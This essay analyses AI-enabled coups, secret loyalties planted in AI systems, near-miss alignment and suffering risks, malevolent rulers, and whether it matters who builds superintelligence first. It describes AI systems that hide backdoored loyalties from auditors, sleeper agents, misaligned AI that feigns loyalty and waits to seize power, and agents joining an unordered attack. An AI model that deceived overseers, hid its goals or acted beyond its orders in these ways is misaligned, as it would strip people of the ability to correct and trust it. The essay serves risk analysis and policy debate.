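Would-be dictators have always needed many people to drive the tanks, guard the ministries and collect the taxes, and any of these people can refuse. AI that did their work would remove that check, possibly well before anyone built a superintelligence.

### Why seizing power takes so many people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025). Some plotters succeeded with only a few battalions because they could stop the rest of the army from intervening. Coups have been rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

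Even a dictator who has already taken power needs police and officials. Amodei points out that there are often limits to how inhumane people are willing to be, which restrains today's autocracies. AI systems might have no such limits.

Davidson and his colleagues are concerned with AI that can control robots and that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking. In 2025 they wrote that such AI was far beyond existing systems but plausible within five or ten years. They calculate that by 2030 one project might run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-equivalent AI. Because the copies would work around the clock, they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that the AI needs no more computing power than a human brain, which may prove too optimistic.

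### Three ways AI could help

The most direct way to seize power is to replace people with AI that obeys one leader. Forethought imagines an army that rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival power is threatening war. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. The robots therefore obey some illegal orders, including orders that make a coup possible.

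A subtler way is to build secret loyalties into AI systems, so that they appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else. In Forethought's main scenario, the US government puts all advanced AI development under Dr Nathan Reeves in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, and uses it to make every later system secretly loyal to him. Outside testers, whose AI is weaker than his, find nothing. The army then fills up with drones, tanks and communication systems loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

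Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Forethought concedes that such deception is still basic, and that giving a leading model a secret loyalty today would take many skilled people, any of whom might reveal the plan. Once AI does the research, a chief executive might be able to do this without their help.

A few people might have AI far more powerful than anyone else's. Rising costs could drive most companies out of the race, or a government could merge the remaining projects. Inside a project, managers might keep access to the most dangerous abilities while withholding them from the public and most employees.

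Someone with this advantage might not need robot soldiers. In one scenario, a head of state uses AI to win landslide elections and find legal grounds for prosecuting his opponents. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign country and claims emergency powers. In another, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the army relies on. The adviser then tells everyone at once that the officers' coup has already succeeded.

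Forethought gives no probability for any of these scenarios. The robot army depends on governments handing a great deal of work to machines, and armies usually do that cautiously. The rigged elections could come sooner because they depend mostly on persuasion and legal advice.

### What would prevent it

Forethought proposes safeguards for each of these dangers:

- Developers should train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty.
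- Outside auditors should examine the training data and code as well as the finished model, because hidden loyalties may not show up in its behaviour.
- No one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies should buy from several suppliers who rely on different AI projects.
- Several independent groups should have access to the strongest AI, including people from all the main political parties.

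A powerful leader could remove some of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. Forethought replies that a leader couldn't change a contract with an AI company alone, and that many people would try a coup only if they found themselves with an easy chance. The reply is plausible for someone tempted by an unexpected opportunity, but less reassuring about someone who has spent years planning.

The last proposal also conflicts with preventing other kinds of misuse. Sharing powerful AI widely makes a coup harder but could help terrorists, so Forethought would share planning abilities broadly and let only a few government bodies oversee weapons research. A single national project might protect its models better from thieves, but nobody outside it would have AI good enough to check its work.

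### Amodei's version

Amodei thinks people should probably worry substantially more about misuse of AI to seize power than about misuse by terrorists. He names four tools that could make a dictatorship very hard to overthrow:

- Millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen.
- AI could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly.
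- A personal AI that had known someone for years could gradually change their opinions.
- A "virtual Bismarck" could advise a ruler on strategy, including how best to use the other three.

Amodei is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He then ranks democracies with advanced AI, followed by undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. Democratic governments have safeguards against turning their armies on their own citizens, but he fears these may fail when a few people can operate the weapons.

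He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect a country from a rival with powerful AI. The rival might find the submarines that carry the missiles, or take over through surveillance and propaganda without ever giving an obvious reason to launch. Defences such as better drones would work only for countries with comparable AI. He therefore wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. This policy could encourage a race between states.

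All this assumes that somebody controls the AI. Alignment pessimists think that assumption is almost certainly false for superintelligence.

### Who would end up with the power?

Barnett and Scher take the risk of people seizing power seriously. They consider a US national project, in which the government races to build superintelligence and control AI development everywhere. They rate its risk of permanent bad values or conditions as High, compared with Medium if governments mostly leave companies alone, but they also rate its risk of loss of control as High. They think the project could give the United States a decisive advantage only if the superintelligence were "miraculously" aligned with its developers' intentions.

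MIRI argues that a US victory in the AI race would be unstable even if the country managed to use its AI to exert power over others, because the advanced models "would immediately or eventually end up with the power". MIRI's argument is about a state, but the same reasoning applies to a person who takes over the state.

A pessimist can ignore would-be dictators more easily if an AI would take power "immediately" rather than "eventually." If it takes power immediately, the coup never succeeds and the plotter has only helped an AI take over, whereas if it does so later, the coup succeeds and people live under a dictator until he loses control.

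### Could the coup succeed?

The claim that a few people couldn't use AI to seize power before an AI could seize it is most convincing when those people start with little power. Someone who secretly builds an army with AI needs AIs that can invent weapons, run factories and defeat a state. Those AIs could probably defeat the state for themselves, and Karnofsky has argued that AIs with roughly human skills could do so if there were enough of them.

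A sitting president needs much less from AI, because he already has an army, a legal claim to obedience and millions of supporters. He may only need machines to replace the soldiers and officials who would refuse to help him. An AI acting for itself would have none of those advantages, so AI could be capable of keeping a president in office illegally before it could seize a country alone.

Forethought's scenarios also differ in how much obedience they require:

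| Way of seizing power | What the AI must be able to do | How obedient it must be |
|---|---|---|
| A leader uses AI advice to weaken courts and win elections | Plan and persuade better than his opponents | It must give him useful answers |
| A president replaces soldiers and officials | Do their ordinary work reliably | It must follow orders that people would refuse |
| A chief executive plants a secret loyalty | Do AI research without people | It must pass his chosen goal on to its successors |
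| A chief executive secretly builds an army | Design and make weapons far better than anyone else's | It must hand the army over to him |

The obedience argument is strongest against the last two. Suppose a secret loyalty has a 90% chance of surviving each time one generation of AI builds the next. If those chances are independent, it has a 59% chance of surviving five generations and only a 35% chance of surviving ten. A chief executive who could do much better would have solved a large part of the inner alignment problem. But he might settle for a crude hidden trigger, which requires less of the AI than lasting loyalty to him.

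The argument is weakest when a leader only wants advice from an AI. The hackers who used Claude in 2025 got a lot of work out of it even though it sometimes made things up, and a politician could also check an AI's advice before acting on it.

Misalignment wouldn't necessarily stop a coup either, because an AI can hide it. Forethought accepts that people might use misaligned AI by mistake, and thinks such a coup "might well temporarily succeed" until the AI seizes power itself. Visible misalignment would deter a careful plotter, though. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that no one had ordered, and someone planning a coup wouldn't want to rely on agents like those.

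The pessimists' claim could still hold because of timing. If superintelligence arrives in five years and armies need ten to replace their soldiers with robots, no president will have a robot army before a misaligned AI takes over. But a president could use AI to rig elections and silence opponents during those five years.

### Would the ruler keep control?

A coup would make it easier for AI to take over. One commenter on Forethought's forum post *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that most people would oppose the plotter, so he couldn't use them to supervise his AI and would have to trust it. After the coup, he might replace even his closest allies with machines, leaving nobody to warn him or switch the machines off.

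The same participant thought that if the AI could have kept the country but handed it to the plotter, alignment was apparently working, so the risk of a later AI takeover should be much lower. Another participant disagreed, because a misaligned AI might still find a human ruler useful and wait to take over until it had more power.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many disloyal AIs would wait and on how likely the AI was to be loyal in the first place. The invented numbers below show how confident the ruler should be in the AI's loyalty after it hands over power, assuming that a loyal AI always does so.

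| Chance of loyalty before the coup | If 20% of disloyal AIs would hand over power and wait | If 80% would |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 56% |
| 5% | 21% | 6% |

The most pessimistic people start near the bottom row and expect a clever AI to wait, so a successful coup by people using AI would hardly change their minds. They might well be right that the AI endangered the new ruler, but he could still rule for years before it acted against him.

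Their claim that the AI would "eventually" take over leaves open how long that would take. If the ruler faces a constant hazard of 0.5 a year of losing control to his AI, he has almost no chance of lasting twenty years. If the hazard is 0.02 a year, his chance is 67%. He eventually loses power in both cases, but in the second a whole generation may live under him first.

The hazard depends partly on whether the coup leader stops AI development. He would have good reason to stop, since he would no longer have domestic rivals and a more capable AI might overthrow him, but a race with other countries would give him a reason to continue. One participant in the discussion suggested that a country far enough ahead to suffer an AI-enabled coup might soon be able to stop other countries' projects too. If other countries were close behind, reckless competition would probably continue.

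Stopping development would also leave in place the AI already running his army and government. It would protect him only if that AI couldn't yet overthrow him or didn't want to.

Some participants concluded that a coup might be the best thing that could happen, if rule by a person would be only a tenth as bad as rule by AI and a coup ended the race that makes AI takeover likely. On those assumptions, a coup would be an improvement whenever the chance of AI takeover without one was above 10%. But an AI takeover could still follow the coup and destroy the remaining nine tenths of what people value. If the chance of takeover is 30% without a coup, a coup helps only if it cuts that chance to below about 22%. A coup that removed human supervision could easily raise it instead, and the claim that a human ruler would be only a tenth as bad is also disputed.

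Preventing coups does not have to make AI takeover more likely. Fear of a coup could lead governments to demand that AI systems be audited for secret loyalties, and the same audits might reveal goals that nobody intended.

### If alignment works

Solving alignment would make coups and other kinds of misuse easier, and it wouldn't settle who controls the AI or whom it serves. The first government or company with AI that did most kinds of work better than people would control much of the world's ability to produce things, including weapons. Ordinary laws might not restrain it. Giving everyone a copy of the AI wouldn't make them equally powerful, because whoever owned the most computers could run the most copies.

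Amodei adds that the leader's AI could design the next generation of AI and so widen the lead. Even if several countries kept pace with one another, each could use its AI to oppress its own people, who would have no AI of their own.

One answer is to build AI with good values of its own, so that it refuses to help with a coup. In the forum discussion, a critic objected that if those values turned out to be terrible, nobody could correct them. The critic also thought such an AI would probably begin by taking over, since many people would always disagree with its values. AI that people can correct avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide who may correct it.

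Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose power without a coup or a rebellious AI. In their view, governments and economies serve people fairly well largely because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and often become less responsive to them. AI could weaken that need everywhere, as companies and governments replaced people one job at a time to keep up with their competitors. Governments might then live on taxes from AI companies and use AI police, while voters still elected politicians who relied on AI to write and explain the laws. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also lobby against reversing the change. Each AI might do exactly what its owner asked, yet people could end up unable to influence the institutions they depend on, or even to secure food and shelter.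 The argument doesn't depend on alignment failing, but the process might take decades, so pessimists who expect superintelligence within a few years can reasonably think that most of it would never happen.

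## Could near success at alignment, or a cruel ruler, be worse than extinction?

Pessimists give misuse of superintelligence little weight because they think it is unlikely. But an unlikely outcome can matter more than a likely one if it is bad enough. An AI that almost shares human values might produce such an outcome, and so might a cruel person who controls an obedient AI.

### How bad a rare outcome has to be

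Suppose superintelligence has a 95% chance of causing human extinction and a 0.5% chance of leading to a fate worse than extinction, meaning a future with so much lasting suffering that extinction would be preferable. The expected harm from each outcome is its probability multiplied by how bad it is. Extinction is 190 times as likely, so the worse fate contributes more expected harm if it is more than 190 times as bad.

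Many people believe that some lives are worse than death. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being confined to bed as worse than dying. The patients were judging these conditions in advance, so the survey doesn't show how they would feel about living with them.

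Whether a whole civilisation could suffer a fate 190 times as bad as extinction depends on how bad someone thinks extinction is. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, regards 10²⁰ miserable lives as exactly as bad as 10²⁰ happy lives are good. If extinction counts as zero, replacing the happy future with the miserable one loses twice as much value as replacing it with extinction. So *w* is only 2, and a 0.5% risk of the miserable future hardly matters beside a 95% risk of extinction.

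Other people care about the lives that already exist and see no loss in happy people never being born. For them, the loss from extinction is about 8 billion lives. A future in which 1.5 trillion people each suffered something as bad as an early death would then reach the threshold. That is a small number in this literature, where Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for torture might give priority to preventing a fate worse than extinction, however unlikely it was.

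So two people could agree on every probability and still rank the dangers in opposite orders.

Sotala and Gloor also claim that suffering on an astronomical scale is comparable to extinction in probability as well as severity. They describe several ways it could happen but don't estimate how likely any of them is. Someone who thinks extinction is 95% likely could agree with them only if much of the suffering came after extinction, in minds that the AI created for its own purposes.

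### Almost the right goals

Brian Tomasik discusses near misses, AIs whose goals are close to the intended ones but wrong in some important respect, in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. An AI with random goals has little reason to keep people alive. In the usual thought experiment, an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone and uses the material. An AI with nearly the right goals might try to fill the universe with people, or minds like theirs, and could get something about their lives badly wrong.

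In Tomasik's first example, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, and it creates vast numbers of creatures with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. In his second, an AI contains a perfect formula for everything people value, but an error puts a minus sign in front of it. The AI then works to make the world as bad as possible by human standards.

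He calls the second example a toy and hopes it is unrealistic. Engineers could guard against a stray error in the computer's memory, and independent teams could check the formula. But small slips sometimes reverse an instruction. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign chairman, asked the IT staff about an email that urged Podesta to change his password. One of them meant to reply that the email was illegitimate but wrote "legitimate", and hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

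Sotala and Gloor describe how an AI that learned human values from history might give too much weight to the wrong ones. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper sexual dreams, which they thought worse than the mother's pain. An AI with such priorities might build a world that satisfied many human values but still contained a great deal of pain.

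Tomasik uses a simple calculation to show how even a tiny chance of such a catastrophe might outweigh the benefits of giving an AI a concern for suffering. Suppose that the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, and that an AI whose goal was reversed, from preventing suffering to causing it, would create all of it. If including a concern for suffering in the AI's goals adds more than a one-in-a-million chance of this reversal, it does more harm than good on average, even if the AI would otherwise have prevented all suffering. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether this risk makes concern for suffering harmful on balance. He suspects that such concern does good at least among people who can research these questions, but he is less sure about trying to build it into an AI.

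An AI with random goals could also cause suffering, so the contrast with one whose goals are nearly right is not so sharp. Sotala and Gloor think an AI indifferent to suffering might build worker programs that feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to control them, or simulate conscious people to study them. Tomasik adds that a near-miss AI might know enough about human values to avoid causing the worst agony, whereas a paperclip-making AI wouldn't try to avoid it. He doesn't think it obvious that near misses would cause more suffering overall.

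### Why pessimists expect few near misses

Developers would have to get almost everything right to produce a near miss. MIRI's writers think nobody can reliably give a superintelligence even a crude goal, so they expect failures to fall much further short of alignment.

Yudkowsky (2017) adds in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that outcomes worse than extinction are a much smaller target than extinction itself. Most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills us. To create a hell, an AI would have to aim for particular, very bad outcomes.

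Even an AI with almost the right goals might produce something closer to nothing than to a hell. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in "An even deeper atheism", discusses Yudkowsky's idea that value is fragile. Remove boredom from an otherwise perfect list of human values, and the AI might replay one ideal experience forever. Remove consciousness, and it might build a flourishing society with nobody there to enjoy it. Yudkowsky thinks such futures would be worthless, but they don't contain agony, so for the purposes of the ranking they belong with extinction. (Carlsmith notes that some of his own friends would be happy with the endless bliss.)

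The worst cases could be so bad that Yudkowsky still wants to avoid even very tiny probabilities of them. He thinks designers can stay well away from them because they are narrow targets. An AI with a complete account of human values would also know what people dread most. A sign error could turn the AI towards those outcomes, and a rival could extort concessions by threatening to bring them about.

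He considers giving the AI a decoy, a harmless event that it regards as the worst thing possible, such as a particular meaningless number being written on a piece of paper. If the AI's goals were reversed, it would fill the universe with those pieces of paper instead of bringing about what people fear. But he thinks a capable AI would see that the paper was likely to appear only because the AI dreaded it, and would remove that dread from its successors.

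He prefers an early AI that does limited tasks and never learns the whole of human values. It would avoid large effects that its operators had not approved, and could treat "everyone dead" and "worse than everyone dead" as the same kind of bad outcome. Reversing its goals would then not make it pursue an outcome worse than extinction. This seems a sensible protection against accidents, but it leaves more decisions to the operators, and a cruel operator could approve cruel effects.

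### When better alignment raises the risk

If pessimists think near misses are improbable because alignment is so far from working, near misses may become more likely as alignment improves. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of zero, and none at 100% because nobody would have a reason to earn anything. Similarly, near misses hardly ever happen with no alignment research, because nobody is aiming at human values, and never happen with perfect alignment, so the risk peaks somewhere in between.

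Some invented numbers show how much this matters. The last two columns give the expected harm, where 100 is certain extinction.

| State of alignment | Extinction | Near miss worse than extinction | Harm if the near miss is twice as bad | Harm if it is 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 95% | 0.5% | 96 | 105 |
| Middling | 50% | 10% | 70 | 250 |
| Good | 5% | 2% | 9 | 45 |

If a near miss is only twice as bad as extinction, every improvement in alignment reduces the expected harm. If it is 20 times as bad, going from poor to middling alignment more than doubles the expected harm, although going all the way to good alignment cuts it by more than half.

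Suppose alignment work keeps some AIs from having deadly goals, and a share *s* of those become near misses while the rest turn out well. The general rule behind the table is that the work does good on average only if *s* is less than 1/*w*. With *w* at 190, it does harm on average if more than one in 190 of those AIs becomes a near miss.

Sotala and Gloor still expect ordinary alignment research to reduce the risk of mass suffering, because most people don't want such suffering. They also suggest giving an AI a simple, unambitious fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails safety checks. Making an AI avoid creating a hell should be easier, they argue, than making it create a utopia. They warn against using "reduce suffering" as the fallback goal, because rival AIs could then create suffering to blackmail the AI.

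A pessimist would doubt that anyone could install the fallback either, since it is also a goal that developers choose. Tomasik thinks people worried about near misses can do more by studying how to avoid them than by pushing for more or less alignment research in general. By the pessimists' estimates, the world is still at the far left of the curve, where near misses are rare. But pessimists have no reason to expect it to stay there if alignment research makes progress and people keep building more capable AI.

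### A ruler who wants people to suffer

A superintelligence that faithfully served a cruel ruler would pursue exactly the goals the ruler intended, so it would not be a near miss at alignment.

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, concentrate on people who score very high on some or all of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating others and ignoring morality in order to gain money or power.
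- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a hunger for admiration.
- Psychopathy: callousness, boldness, and a lack of empathy and guilt.
- Sadism: taking pleasure in other people's pain.

Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Hitler ordered a film of the slow hanging of people who had plotted to kill him and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched it over and over. Althaus and Baumann suspect that people this cruel are overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, partly because Machiavellian and narcissistic people often crave power and may be good at getting it. The most dangerous ones also have enough self-control to hide what they are. Prison studies and clinical diagnoses mostly miss them, and they can easily cheat on a questionnaire.

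Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin who has an aligned AI and can upload his mind to a computer. Unlike past tyrants, he could become immortal. Nobody would be left to restrain him, and he might eventually control far more than the Earth.

They call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broad dangers such as war and extremism fairly weak. They note that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, and that ideology or political instability may explain the atrocities better than personality does. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, took their argument seriously but found fewer promising opportunities to work on the problem than on the organisation's top priorities.

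A ruler might also be cruel out of conviction. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a later essay, describes a survey of 1,084 people in several countries. Some respondents agreed that if hell didn't exist we should create it, chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan gave all three answers, as did between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

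Agreeing with a survey question is easy, and many of these people might recoil from a real hell. But the survey does suggest that a ruler could want one without being a sadist. The same essay suggests that the worst futures may come from fanatics misusing an obedient AI rather than from misaligned AI. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that more time to think might not help, because malevolent and fanatical people might keep their values even after careful thought.

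Pessimists can answer that permanent rule needs an AI that obeys permanently. A misaligned AI might serve a dictator for years before turning on him, as it might in the coups described earlier, but his rule would not be permanent. The chance of lasting obedience therefore does limit the risk of everlasting cruel rule.

The 0.5% at the start of this section is roughly what the cap allows. In the earlier example, a superintelligence had a 5% chance of obeying someone, and people misused a third of the obedient ones. If three in ten of those misuses led to permanent and cruel rule, the probability of such rule would be 0.5%. The next table changes the chance of obedience, keeps the other two shares fixed, and assumes that a disobedient superintelligence kills everyone.

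| Chance that a superintelligence obeys someone | Extinction | Permanent cruel rule | How many times as bad as extinction the rule must be to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.5% | 190 |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 1.1 |

The three-in-ten share is a guess and probably too high, since most misuse doesn't involve ruling the world. If the true share were three in a hundred, every number in the last column would be ten times as large. But the column falls steeply whatever the share, so someone optimistic about alignment doesn't need unusual moral views to worry more about cruel rulers than about extinction.

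According to Carlsmith, people in Yudkowsky's camp get impatient when asked whose values an AI should have, and reply that everybody is about to die and the questioner is fighting over a poisoned banana. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this, because the question can divide people who need to cooperate. But he also thinks the question exposes a weakness in the theory of fragile value. If slightly wrong goals are enough to ruin the future, most humans would also ruin it by each other's standards, since no two of them want exactly the same things. If human differences don't have that effect, one can ask why an AI's must. Carlsmith believes that a great many humans would do far better than a paperclip maker.

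### Rule by a person or rule by an AI

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares the two and leans towards thinking that rule by AI would be less bad. He presents the essay as a rough note and is less confident in it than in his other work.

He first observes that current AI systems behave better than most people. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. Developers reward AIs for kindness and honesty, and can monitor them far more closely than society monitors any person. An AI would also be less likely to want revenge or enjoy cruelty, and one clever enough to seize the world would probably avoid some disastrous mistakes that a human ruler might make.

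But the comparison is between an AI that *has* seized power and a person who has. If an AI has seized power, that suggests its alignment failed. Davidson thinks it is mainly evidence that the AI wouldn't accept human control, and weaker evidence that its goals are bad. The strength of the evidence about its goals makes a large difference. Suppose 80% of AIs have good values. If those with bad values are nine times as likely to seize power, only 31% of the AIs that take over have good values. If they are only a third more likely to seize power, 75% do.

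The same reasoning applies to people. If 5% of people are cruel, and cruel people are 20 times as likely as others to seize power, about half of those who seize it are cruel. But Davidson notes that many nasty people behave badly to get ahead, and that someone who already ruled a world of plenty would have less need to.

He also sees a weakness in his argument about kindness. Developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward it for results rather than for being nice. An AI shaped mostly by that kind of training might create a future with little that people value.

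Many readers disagreed with Davidson in the LessWrong comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One said they came away thinking human takeover would be better on average, but were very uncertain. Another thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, and expected the shift towards training for results to make it hard.

A reader who shares the pessimists' view repeated their objection that good behaviour in training is no evidence of a capable AI's goals. Davidson's adjustment for the takeover changes almost nothing for a pessimist, because someone who gives an AI a 1% chance of having good values will still give it about 1% after it takes over, even on the more favourable of the two assumptions above.

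Another objection was that a human ruler would be much less likely to kill everyone, because most of what people want beyond food and comfort involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. A sceptic replied that past tyrants needed followers, and that a Hitler who could replace anyone with an AI might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The objector answered that survivors could still hope for something better, whereas extinction is final. That argument is strong for an ordinary dictator but much weaker for an immortal one with an army of obedient machines.

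Readers also disagreed about how far a tyrant's cruelty would reach. One expected it to be worst close to him, because few power-hungry people have strong feelings about distant galaxies. Another pointed out that many people have ugly opinions about how others should live. A third argued that an AI would have none of the reasons humans have for hurting one another, such as revenge, religious dogma, envy and sexual desire, unless people put them there.

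Much of this disagreement is about how bad the worst outcome would be. Suppose that out of 100 AI takeovers, 90 leave nothing of value and 10 turn out fairly well. Out of 100 human takeovers, 80 turn out fairly well, 15 leave nothing of value and 5 lead to a fate worse than extinction. Human takeovers turn out fairly well eight times as often, but they are the worse gamble for anyone who thinks the worst fate is more than 15 times as bad as extinction. If a pessimist assumes instead that all 100 AI takeovers leave nothing of value, the threshold rises only to 17.

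One participant thought that someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where it barely fails with worlds where it barely succeeds, rather than averages over all takeovers, because their work can usually affect only the close cases. The participant took this as mildly good news about AI rule, because an almost aligned AI would probably keep some human values. Tomasik's examples suggest the opposite, since an AI that kept some human values and got others wrong would be the most likely to keep people alive and make them miserable.

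## Does it matter who builds superintelligence first?

Alignment pessimists think it makes almost no difference who builds superintelligence first. Many people in governments and AI companies reason instead that a cruel ruler with an obedient superintelligence could be worse than extinction, so it seems important that somebody better builds it first.

### The case for winning

Supporters of the race-to-win view think a responsible company or country should build superintelligence before a worse one does. They assume that somebody will build it whatever any one company or country decides, that the builder's values and caution will shape what happens next, and that nobody will easily catch up with the first to succeed. If they are right, a responsible builder who holds back doesn't prevent superintelligence and lets somebody worse build it first.

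Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that it matters who builds superintelligence first in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to start doing AI research and squeeze years of progress into a much shorter time. A lead of a few years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage in weapons over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He also thought a lead would make the technology safer, because a country a year or two ahead, unlike one only a month or two ahead, could spend some of that time on alignment. Once its lead was clear, the United States could offer China a share of the benefits in return for giving up the race.

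Amodei made a similar case in January 2026. He wants to make sure that no authoritarian country is the first to have AI that designs its own successors, since its lead could then keep growing. He called stopping AI, or even slowing it much, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, the authoritarian countries would carry on. He proposed denying China advanced chips for a few years, which would give the democracies time to build AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. He admitted that taking time to build AI safely is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian states.

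The US government also wants to win. It called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 President Trump told reporters "whoever wins AI wins", according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). He accepted that governments can put guardrails on AI but said "negative forces" were exaggerating its dangers. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also thought winning would itself help deal with the risks.

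China's leaders talk less about a race, but Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies believes they see one too. MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*, which quotes her, notes that nobody has made clear what winning would mean or whether there is a finishing line.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which their models improve, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

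He still holds the race-to-win view, but thinks the leader should use more of its lead for safety. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he doesn't want any slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports chip restrictions and better protection against model theft.

### Why pessimists say the winner doesn't matter

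*The Problem*, published by MIRI, argues that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), everyone dies, whether the builder is a company or an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. MIRI thinks people misunderstand this because they are used to other technologies. A country possesses the missiles it builds, but a superintelligence would have plans of its own, so its builder would not possess it in the same way. MIRI writes that instead "the ASI has you." It explicitly rejects the idea that the "right" people need to build superintelligence before the "wrong" people do.

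Soares has said that his argument relies heavily on people having very little ability to keep AIs under control. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, a podcast interview recorded in late 2025, Mounk asked him when it would be too late for humanity to act. Soares answered that a sufficiently capable and fast AI running somewhere without anyone's knowledge would be enough, though things might be different if people had successfully kept other AIs under control. Someone who thinks a careful company could control its AI therefore has a reason to care which company builds superintelligence first.

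Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, said in an interview with Greenberg (2026), *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, that "nobody wins in a race to be the first to lose control". But he also called the wish for American dominance "a fairly reasonable view" for someone who sees AI only as a source of economic and military strength. He thinks Trump's mistake is to leave out the risk of losing control, and that Trump would think very differently if he believed in that risk.

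Bourgon is less certain of disaster than some of his colleagues. He said he would put the chance at 75% or more on some days and at 25% on others. He said either figure would be unacceptable to him, as it would be for an aeroplane he was about to board.

He also accepts that if alignment worked, people would still have to decide whom to trust with so much power. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sees two major risks. One is that people lose control of AI, and the other is that one person or company ends up with too much power.

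Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but raises a difficulty for Amodei. In *The Race to What?*, he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Amodei could answer that controlling AI will be hard but possible, and that this is why he wants to use the lead for safety. That answer is consistent, but it means that his case for winning depends on whether his hopes for alignment are justified.

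### How much the winner is worth

The value of building superintelligence first depends on whether it is aligned. Suppose an aligned superintelligence is worth 1 if one's own side builds it and 0.2 if a rival does, while a misaligned one is worth 0 whoever builds it. These numbers, like those in the rest of this section, are invented.

| Chance that alignment succeeds | Value if one's own side builds it | Value if the rival builds it | What winning is worth |
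|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

Building superintelligence first is always worth 0.8 times the chance that alignment succeeds. If that chance is 50%, being first is worth 0.4. If it is 2%, being first is worth only 0.016, which is less than the 0.02 gained by raising one's own side's chance of alignment by two percentage points.

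The 75% row roughly fits Amodei, who, as Bourgon recalls, has put the chance that AI goes very badly at 25%. The bottom row fits a weaker version of the pessimists' view. Soares wrote in September 2026 that many AI researchers now accept at least a 10% chance of human extinction if companies rush to build superintelligence. A 10% chance is far too low to defeat the race-to-win view, because who builds superintelligence first stops mattering only to someone who is almost sure that alignment will fail.

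### When it is better to let a rival win

The table assumes that both sides are equally likely to succeed at alignment and that racing does no harm. But a builder in a hurry will probably take less care. Suppose one's own side has a 50% chance of succeeding at alignment if it takes its time, but only a 30% chance if it races. Racing and winning is then worth 0.3. Giving way to a rival, who then has no reason to hurry and succeeds half the time, is worth 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, a third as much.

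Now suppose the rival is merely a competitor with somewhat different values, so its aligned superintelligence would be worth 0.8. Giving way is then worth 0.4, and racing is a mistake. The two choices are equally good when the rival's aligned superintelligence is worth 0.6.

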